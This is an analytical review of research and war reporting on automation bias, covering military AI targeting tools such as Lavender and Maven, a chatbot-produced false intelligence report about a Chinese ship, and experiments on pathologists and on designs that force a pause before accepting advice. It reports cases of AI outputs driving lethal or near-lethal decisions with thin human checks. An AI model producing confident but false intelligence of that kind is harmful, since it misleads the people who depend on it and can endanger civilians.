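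The cadets resisted advice from a human analyst about as much as advice from an AI. They switched on 6.1% of trials with the analyst and 6.5% with the AI, a little over half the civilians' rates of 11.1% and 12.1%. An education that taught cadets to be wary of algorithms should have reduced switching more with the AI than with the analyst. General confidence, military training in decision-making or skill at the task would reduce it similarly with both.

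Attitudes to AI are another possible explanation. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions while collecting emissions data from company reports. Their existing attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any other factor, and sceptics caught more of the AI's errors. In the aircraft study, the cadets were more sceptical than the civilians that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed, while among civilians agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. But the aircraft study's broader measure of attitudes did not predict errors, and the two groups scored nearly the same on it.

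*Bias in the Loop* also found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type in a corrected value to reject one. In the aircraft task, participants made a single choice whether they kept their answer or changed it. A cadet who resists bad advice under those conditions might accept it when using software in which approving a target takes one click and refusing it takes a written reason.

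The two groups differed in several further ways:

- The civilians answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of using chatbots could well change how people treat an AI's advice.
- The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy in the United States. The model comparing the two groups does not adjust for country.
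- Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Those who volunteered may have been more conscientious than their classmates, and more so than people filling in a commercial survey.

A stronger test would first train all the cadets to recognise the aircraft equally well, then teach a randomly chosen half about AI errors, and record how long each cadet took to respond. Neither study reports response times, so the cadets may have resisted bad advice because they saw at once that it was wrong, or because they spent longer thinking about it on a screen with no apparent time limit. An officer who needs that extra time would do worse with a countdown running, and under management by exception she could recognise a mistaken strike too late to veto it.

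## Serving soldiers and AI targeting: experiments and wartime reports

The West Point cadets had not yet commanded troops and faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel, whose army had reportedly used AI to find targets in Gaza. The participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine than from a human officer. This result is hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli operators approved machine-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds.

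### A replica of a targeting system

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a project in which researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real military decision-support system and ran two experiments with the replica. Participants decided whether to approve possible strikes. The main comparison was between intelligence from AI and intelligence from human analysts. The scenarios also differed in how much harm to civilians the strike was likely to cause.

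*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants preferred human intelligence most clearly when the expected civilian harm was high, and that the gap between human and machine disappeared when they received more detailed information. The study's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), says only that the aversion to AI was reduced. Neither account gives the approval rates.

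According to a commenter discussing the paper on Schneier's post, the extra detail was three pieces of source data shown with each scenario in the second experiment. If nobody in the first experiment saw such data, the effect of detail comes from comparing two groups of participants who may have differed in other ways. The effect is still plausible. An officer reading a colleague's report can assume he looked at more than he wrote down, and can call him with a question. With a machine, she has only what is on the screen, so a few lines about where a conclusion came from may matter more to her.

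The stronger preference for humans in the high-harm scenarios could be reasonable. Suppose an officer thinks a colleague's identification is 95% likely to be right and a machine's 85%. She could sensibly approve a strike based on either identification if few civilians are nearby, but only on the colleague's if a mistake would kill dozens. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary indicates that participants knew how accurate either source was, so it is unclear whether their preference was algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

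The experiments test how the source of advice affects decisions, but they don't test disagreement with that advice. Participants apparently didn't commit to a judgement of their own before seeing the recommendation, so a refusal could mean that they doubted the target, or that they accepted it but expected too much harm to civilians. Neither account mentions a time limit, so the results provide no evidence about operators who answer too late.

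Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. But a preference for human advice doesn't show that people check a machine's advice well. Suppose officers approve 95% of the strikes that analysts propose and 85% of those that a machine proposes. They favour the analysts, but if they can't tell which of the machine's targets are wrong, they will still approve 85% of the wrong ones. To rule out automation bias, the researchers would have to include wrong recommendations that participants could have detected, and count how many they approved.

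The same commenter reports that participants who were men, political conservatives or more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. An army at war may include more vengeful people than an experiment does, and they may readily approve strikes whether a person or an AI proposes them.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Trainee officers in Australia took almost no notice of "vision AI", software that draws boxes around objects in a video and labels them. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested it in experiments for the Australian Army in 2024, reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

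Each trainee played a gunner covering colleagues on foot from 500 metres away. In each of twelve clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and eventually produced an object. The right decision was to shoot if the object was a rifle or another gun, and to hold fire if it was a camera or a phone. The researchers varied the stranger's clothing or sex. They also added imitation AI labels to some of the clips, and not all of the labels were correct.

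Fifty-four trainees watched clear footage, and the labels had no detectable effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected the footage had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and showed them to 27 other trainees. The labels again had no detectable effect.

| Share of correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
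| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say these percentages are for the clips with the rifle and the camera, but trainees got only about 61% of those clips right in the clear footage and 49% in the blurred footage. The table's columns average 77.6% and 69.4%, exactly the trainees' accuracy over all the clips, so the table probably covers all of them.

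If the three kinds of clip were equally common, trainees made only about 108 decisions with each in the blurred test, so an effect of nearly ten percentage points could have gone undetected.

The trainees' mistakes were mostly shots at unarmed people. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude instead that trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that in clear footage 96.1% of decisions were correct when the trainee should have held fire, and 68.9% when the trainee should have shot. Their own statistical model contradicts this. With an incorrect label, the model predicts a correct decision 94% of the time for a stranger in uniform with a rifle, but only 32% of the time for the same stranger with a camera, which means that about two trainees in three would shoot the person with the camera.

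The researchers probably misread one of their charts. Its caption says the results are sorted by what participants decided. If the caption is right, 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct, as were 68.9% of decisions to shoot. These figures fit both the model and the overall accuracy of 77.6% if half of the clips showed a weapon.

Trainees mistook the camera for a weapon, probably because of its odd shape. A correct label should have helped most with the camera, but the published model estimates the effect of labels only for rifles and cameras together.

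The trainees may have been right to ignore the labels. The briefing had warned them that the AI could be wrong, and many reported that they stopped trusting it after its first error. If half the labels were wrong, a trainee whose own judgement was right 70% of the time had no reason to defer to them. The students in the drone experiments deferred to a robot that was just as unreliable, but they had only a fading memory of the picture to rely on. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) similarly suggests that people prefer what they can see for themselves.

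Trainees reported more influence from the labels when the clips were blurred. After clips with incorrect labels, 34% of answers in the clear test described a negative effect on the decision, compared with 45% in the blurred test. After clips with correct labels, answers describing a positive effect rose from 29% to 38%. The labels may therefore have had some effect in the blurred clips that a sample of 27 people was too small to detect.

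Trainees who did nothing for 20 seconds counted as having held fire, so the results can't distinguish those who had decided not to shoot from those who were undecided. Some trainees found the clips too slow and felt no urgency, which suggests few ran out of time.

### Lavender and the 20-second approval

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes three of the digital tools the Israeli military has used to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel lists buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. "Where's Daddy?" is meant to detect when a target has reached a particular place.

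Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine +972 and its partners. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, the software learned the characteristics of known militants from photographs, phone data and social connections, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

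*Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a second commenter on Schneier's post, says reports suggested that many operators approved a name in as little as 20 seconds. That is the fast end of the range, and a typical approval may have taken longer. As far as the reports show, there was no countdown, and the operators seem to have been quick because they had little to do.

International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports, citing +972, that when checking a target, officers didn't have to examine why the machine had chosen that person or look at the raw intelligence behind the choice, and concentrated on making sure the target was male. The military's internal checks had reportedly found that at least 10% of the targets had no apparent association with Hamas.

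Checking only the target's sex would reveal that Lavender had picked out a woman, but not that it had mistaken a man with a civilian job for a militant. The second mistake was a real possibility because, according to Fortune, the data used to train Lavender included some civil defence workers. An operator who makes only this check has not judged whether the target is a militant, and so has no opinion on that question that could conflict with the software's recommendation.

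GZERO Media's *Israel's Lethal AI* reports that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, but told CNN that it was not using AI to identify terrorists. The disagreement may be partly about what "identify" means. If software ranks people and an officer approves each name, the military can maintain that the officer made the identification, while critics can reply that 20 seconds per name is too short to identify anybody.

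Other accounts describe a more careful process. A legal expert named Mimran told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations after a system located a target, in which a team of experts weighed the value of the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality of the attack. He called the Gospel a tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. His account doesn't refute the claim about Lavender, because the Gospel proposes buildings, and a military could well review those carefully while approving people on a list in seconds. In *The Triage Trap*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Talbert (2026) describes the Lavender reporting as politically contested. The system's records of approval times would resolve much of the dispute.

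An intelligence officer told the Guardian that everyone had lost people on 7 October 2023 and that the machine's objectivity made the work "easier on us", in Ynetnews's translation. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a soldier who had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and said that the machine "did it coldly". These are probably two versions of the same remark, so they show only that one officer preferred the machine.

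### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States has been open about using AI against Iran, but not about the details. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many people must have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared a lot of the targets long before.

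The U.S. military combined Maven with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to find and prioritise targets in real time, according to a Georgia Tech article (2026). But early in the Iran war, CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* noted that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the model. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* insist that AI only supports the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

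Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their designers intended, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Talbert worries about an earlier stage. If software selects which buildings a commander sees, she can't choose a better one that it left out, even if she rejects the one on her screen.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that US forces had begun planning to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war, after an intelligence report warned that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays CNN's finding that an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the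 cargo. One of CNN's anonymous sources said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Officials discovered the error and called off the operation.

*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a personal newsletter, gives the fullest retelling of CNN's story but deserves more caution than the news reports. In this version, the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst used AI again to write this up in standard intelligence report format. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when someone looked into the report.

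This case is the clearest evidence from the Iran war that a person failed to catch an AI error. The analyst was in the best position to check the answer against the intelligence behind it, and passed it on. This may have been automation bias, but the published accounts don't describe what the analyst looked at. The analyst may have checked and misread ambiguous data, or not checked at all.

Aversion to algorithms can protect people against a machine's mistakes only if they know that a machine was involved. The Israeli participants knew whether their intelligence came from AI, but the people who received the report had no particular reason to suspect a chatbot if it looked like any other finished report.

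Someone did catch the error, but Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, stresses that this happened only after the military had deployed aircraft. It isn't clear who raised the doubt or why, so we can't tell whether a routine check worked or the military was lucky. There was no countdown, although the ship's movements may have set a practical deadline. The false report stood until someone challenged it, as the Soviet missile alarm of 1983 did.

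### The school in Minab

AI's part in the deadliest known mistake of the war is much less certain on the evidence so far. Early in the campaign, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* gives the toll as about 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Truthout reported in September that a UN inquiry had found that the strike was a war crime and killed 123 children.

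Preliminary findings on the deadly school strike in Iran point to old data, although suspicion fell on AI almost at once. People briefed on the findings told CNN that US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's database still listed the building as a military site, according to Particle.news. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans.

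The evidence about human checks is thin. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans had approved the strike, but a person can approve a target without verifying it. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, published by Military Times in March, Livingstone (2026) wrote that the central question in the inquiries was whether a human had verified the target's accuracy, and that there was still no official answer.

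Global Security Review's commentary *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* claims that operators validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. If so, the reviews were poor, because the UN inquiry described the civilian sites that the United States hit in the towns of Minab and Lamerd as "clearly identifiable". The operators may have used old images, or looked at current ones and seen what the database had led them to expect. According to the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

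None of this establishes that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. Even if one of them did, the error may have been in the database before any software used it, and a human planner working from the same entry would probably have made the same choice. In that case, the operator and the machine would not have disagreed. A second opinion protects against a mistake only if it draws on different information. The Patriot crew's identification check failed to save the Tornado in 2003 for the same reason.

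The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A school is a fixed target, so whoever reviewed this one could have taken longer. Any hurry came from the pace of the campaign and the number of other targets waiting.

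### How soldiers can distrust a machine and still approve its targets

The Israeli experiments compare how often people approve targets proposed by a machine and by a colleague, while the reports about Lavender describe how long people took to review the machine's targets. Soldiers could approve a colleague's targets more often and still approve most of the machine's within seconds.

Their working conditions could easily push them that way. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a traditional team that finds a hundred legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. The table shows how much reviewing this would take, assuming eight-hour shifts.

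| Targets per day | At one hour each | At 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 reviewers | 17 minutes for one reviewer |
| 1,000 | 125 reviewers | 5.6 hours for one reviewer |

An army that adopts AI targeting software without adding reviewers has to shorten each review or let most of the targets lapse. If commanders also demand a certain number of strikes a day, the army can't let that many lapse, and reviewers will speed up whether or not they trust the software. Participants in an experiment have no backlog and no superior waiting for the next target.

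Orders also affect how much officers rely on AI. According to +972, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender and didn't require them to look at the underlying intelligence. An officer who only confirmed that a target was male had done what her superiors asked. She may have had private doubts of the kind the experiment measured, but the procedure gave her no reason to act on them. The decision to rely on the machine came from superiors, as it largely did with Patriot in 2003.

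If commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong and used the list anyway, they had also accepted those errors before any operator saw a name. At its largest, the list would have included about 3,700 people with no apparent link to Hamas, if the 10% error rate applied to all of it. One can condemn that policy without supposing that anyone overestimated the software, since the dispute is then about how accurate identification must be to justify a killing.

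Operators may also find approval easier to live with because of what Dobos and colleagues call "moral buffering", in which people feel less guilt about a decision when they share it with a machine or with the commanders who authorised its use. The officer who found the work easier because the machine was objective seems to be an example. Buffering should be stronger in a real war than in a simulation, where there is little to feel guilty about.

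Participants may have been more careful because they knew they were in an experiment. One reader of Schneier's post wondered whether soldiers behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Reports about AI targeting in Gaza appeared before the Haifa team described its plans, so participants may also have known which answer would look responsible.

The narrow check is the explanation with the most direct support, because the officers' accounts describe it. Workload is plausible and fits the numbers, but nobody has published approval times for busy and quiet days. A good test would give soldiers a long queue of recommendations, some of them detectably wrong, and randomly vary the queue's length and the check they are ordered to make. Until someone runs that test, the Israeli experiments are evidence of what soldiers prefer when free to decide, but only weak evidence of what they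 do in a campaign.

### What governments have asked for

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, which is not legally binding. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Proposals in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also included measures against automation bias among operators.

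Training might help. The cadets at West Point resisted bad advice better than civilians did, though possibly for reasons other than training. But training would have done little for the operators in the Lavender reports, whose orders apparently didn't require them to look at the evidence. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) recommends practical guidance as well as training, and suggests either binding rules or standards developed from practice.

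The UN talks also concern weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, whereas with Lavender or Maven a person formally approves each strike. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that decision-support systems are just as urgent a problem, because time pressure, human limits and opaque software can together leave that person with little real influence. They would extend "meaningful human control", a principle critics of autonomous weapons often invoke, to these systems.

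Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany are more concerned about what happens when the system works. The laws of war permit but don't require attacks on lawful targets, and armies used to leave many targets alone because they lacked the time to find and review them. Under management by consent, a target isn't attacked until someone approves it. Faster approval removes this limit and can greatly increase the destruction, even if every target is lawful. One remedy they discuss is to presume that a strike assisted by such a system is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that either rule could encourage the defending side to hide more of its forces among civilians.

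## Pathologists under a time limit, and experiments that force a pause

Researchers have tested the effect of time pressure more directly in pathology, by comparing the same experts with and without a time limit. Pathologists examine tissue for disease and routinely estimate what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, usually by eye because counting takes too long. Genetic tests on a tumour need enough tumour DNA to be reliable, so an estimate that is too high can lead doctors to trust a false negative result.

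### One experiment, three papers

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 experts to estimate the tumour content of 20 images. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. They first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that made its own mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and much less reliable on the rest.

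Two other papers analyse the same experiment. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines whether experts favour advice that resembles their own view, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the advice influenced them. The 2026 paper is described as an extension of the first, and *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* has the same number of participants, the same images and the same overall figures for reliance, so agreement among the three papers is not replication.

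The image blurred after seven and a half seconds, but experts could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended, because the researchers wanted an answer for every image. The papers don't include the number of late answers, and there was no default action. The experiment can show how time pressure changes experts' answers, but not how often it stops them from answering.

### Measuring how far an expert moved

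The experts gave numerical estimates, so the researchers could calculate their weight of advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells. An expert working alone estimates 20%, then sees the AI's estimate of 45% and revises hers to 35%. Her weight of advice is (35 − 20) / (45 − 20) = 0.6, so she has moved three fifths of the way to the AI's estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues mostly report a variant, which they call reliance:

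|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|).

In the example this also gives 0.6, but the two measures differ when somebody moves away from the advice. If the expert had gone down to 10%, her weight of advice would be −0.4, but her reliance would be 0.22, as if she had moved part of the way towards the AI.

Two weeks passed between the rounds, so even an expert who ignored the AI would have given slightly different estimates the second time. The variant counts every such change as reliance.

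| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.55 points | 15.29 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.74 points | 12.23 points |
| Average reliance, all images | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct estimates given up for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.42 points | 27.79 points |
| Average reliance in those cases | 0.58 | 0.65 |

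### Correct estimates given up for wrong advice

To count clear mistakes, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one common kind of DNA test requires. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. The expert's estimate in the example moved from the correct side to the wrong one, although she adopted only part of the advice.

In 67 of 560 cases, experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI's. In 38 of these they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake. Following the AI across the threshold thus did slightly more harm than good, even though experts' average error was lower in the round with AI. The average could still improve because most changes didn't cross the threshold. An expert who moves from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55% has improved her estimate without changing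 whether the sample is judged fit for testing.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other areas of medicine. The rate is the 38 cases in which an expert switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, divided by all 560 cases. But this error was possible only when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the paper doesn't say how often that happened. If it happened 100 times, for example, the experts switched to the AI's wrong answer in 38% of those cases.

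In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists got most cases wrong after bad advice. The experiment's figures cover only those cases, so they can't be compared with the 7%. The radiologists also had more reason to trust the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that errors appeared only after that.

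The pathology count also has no comparison group that made both estimates without AI. An expert who says 24% one week may well say 27% two weeks later, so some of the 38 would probably have crossed the threshold anyway. Without that comparison, some of the improvement with AI may also have come from seeing the images a second time.

### What the time limit changed

Experts gave up correct estimates in 19 cases with the time limit and 19 without it. Their errors in those cases were larger under the time limit, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

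The evidence for greater severity is weak. The difference of 8.4 points could easily be chance, because it is less than 1.5 times its standard error, with 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely. The researchers treat these figures as descriptive only.

Greater reliance on the AI also can't explain much of the larger error. A rise from 0.58 to 0.65 means moving an extra 7% of the distance from one's own estimate to the AI's. If the two estimates are 25 points apart, that adds less than two points of error, and if they are 100 points apart, it adds seven. Most of the difference must have another source, such as less accurate estimates by the experts themselves or an unlucky mix of images, unless hurried experts relied most on the advice furthest from their own estimates.

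The rise in reliance over all the images, from 0.49 to 0.55, is better supported and statistically significant. Some of it may come from the formula, because hurried estimates vary more and the formula counts random variation as reliance. But the 2026 paper also reports a model that accounts for direction. In that model, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the time limit, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

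Relying more on the AI when hurried may have been sensible, because experts working alone were less accurate under the time limit, while the AI's estimates stayed the same. Having the AI reduced their average error by 3.1 points with the time limit and 1.8 points without it, although the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. The experts' average confidence in their AI-assisted answers hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the limit and 3.63 with it, so they could not have told from their confidence that they were relying on the AI more.

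Experts with more years in the job relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. This would protect them against bad advice but also make them slower to accept good advice.

### Resisting distant advice, and leaning on it when hurried

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports that, among wrong answers, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of their own first estimate, and 0.43 when it was further away. This seems at first to contradict the picture of experts leaning on the AI. The researchers see it as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with what one already believes. Time pressure seemed to weaken this bias, although they had expected the opposite.

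These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Experts gave less weight to distant advice than to close advice, and they gave more weight to advice in general when hurried. For example, an expert with enough time might move 60% of the way towards close advice and 40% of the way towards distant advice. When rushed, she might move 65% of the way towards close advice and 50% towards distant advice.

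The finding that time pressure weakened confirmation bias may even be the rise in reliance under another name. The researchers measured how much the gap between an expert's final answer and the AI's grew as the gap between her first answer and the AI's grew. If w is her weight of advice, then

advice − final = (1 − w) × (advice − initial).

The slope they measured is therefore 1 − w, so it falls whenever experts give the advice more weight. It fell from 0.65 without the time limit to 0.56 with it, which corresponds to a rise in w from 0.35 to 0.44. The slope could fall this way even if the time limit didn't change how much experts discounted distant advice.

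The evidence that experts resisted distant advice is also flawed, because the comparison covers only cases in which the final answer was wrong by more than five points. When an expert adopted a distant but accurate AI estimate, her final answer was right and the case was left out. For close advice, the researchers kept only cases in which the AI was also wrong, so cases in which the expert adopted the advice stayed in. This selection makes experts look less willing to accept distant advice than they were.

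Some caution about advice that is far from one's own estimate is reasonable. An experienced pathologist who sees 20% tumour cells has more reason to suspect an error if the AI says 80% than if it says 30%. The experts also seem to have been partly able to tell good advice from bad. In the 2026 paper, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own and 0.30 when it was further away. However, a careful second look at the image would have produced some of this difference without any AI.

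Earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure increases reliance on AI, and one reason may be that time can be limited at different stages of a decision. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered alone before seeing an AI's advice. Giving them less time for the first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to revise it usually reduced their reliance. People in a hurry may stay close to whichever answer they have first. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate as they started on each image, so that first answer could be the AI's. An operator who has been watching a vehicle for ten minutes when a recommendation appears is more likely to have her own answer first.

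### Making people wait or decide first

If people rely on advice because it saves effort, a designer can try to make them think before accepting it. Researchers call such a design a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt an expert who may be settling on an answer too soon.

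In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. An AI that was right 75% of the time suggested what to change and explained why. In the first design, participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion. In the second, they had to click to see it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while, according to an on-screen message, the AI processed the image.

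When the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion and explanation at once. People without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that waiting 30 seconds worked better than deciding first.

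Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The pauses seem to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

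Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but that difference was not significant. The stronger evidence of a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure how long people took, so the added time is clear only for the 30-second wait.

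### More time with the advice on the screen

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (*Deciding Fast and Slow*, 2020) left the advice on the screen and varied how long people had to think about it. After practising with feedback, 47 participants predicted whether students would pass a course. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

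Fifteen more seconds therefore helped people catch errors they knew enough to recognize. They disagreed with the AI's other predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had, so the extra time did not make them more suspicious of the AI in general.

To save time, a second experiment with 479 people gave some of them 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. Their overall accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 61.5% for people who had about 18 seconds for every student. Telling people why they had more time helped a little. When the AI was unsure and wrong, those who knew it was unsure were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who had the extra seconds but no explanation. People with the same 25 seconds and no AI were right on 61.8% of these cases, so extra time did not undo the influence of a wrong AI answer, even when people knew the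 AI was unsure. The paper reports no ratings of how people liked the arrangement.

### Deciding first when time is short

Swaroop and colleagues tested a forced first answer under time pressure, which neither of these papers did. They used a game in which people prescribed medicine to sick aliens by following written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds to revise if they had decided first. As in the pathology experiment, people could exceed the recommended time.

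| | Average score (0 to 1) | Seconds per alien | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The timer made people who saw the advice first follow bad recommendations much more often. Deciding before seeing the advice protected people against this, but it took 14 seconds longer per alien and did not significantly improve their scores. At these speeds, a hurried person who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points, while one who decides first treats about 22 aliens and earns about 17 points. A hospital with a full waiting room might reasonably prefer the faster method, but that method would be a poor choice if a single wrong answer could kill someone.

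Among the half of participants who relied most on the AI, deciding before seeing its advice raised hurried participants' scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The other half did about as well when they saw the advice first, and were faster. People who relied too much on the AI early in the session mostly continued to do so, so the researchers suggest that software could in principle identify whom to slow down, though they did not test this.

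In an earlier experiment with 159 people, those who had worked under a time limit kept working quickly after it was removed. If this also happens outside the laboratory, crews who train mainly on rapid drills may hurry even when they have time to check.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later results make forced pauses look less dependable. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The designs worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy demanding thought. Buçinca and colleagues had already found that when the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy such thought get the whole answer right more often, but did not clearly help the others.

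*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, found no significant difference in score between clinicians who consulted an AI first (85%) and those who formed their own opinion first (82%). Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. The trial therefore does not support making clinicians decide first, at least when the AI's help is good on average.

Differences in who took part may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that experts doing their own kind of work showed much weaker automation bias, or none, while several studies that found the bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Buçinca, Rastogi and Swaroop all recruited online. Some of their participants may have followed the AI to finish sooner, and a pause would help them more than a professional who is already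 checking.

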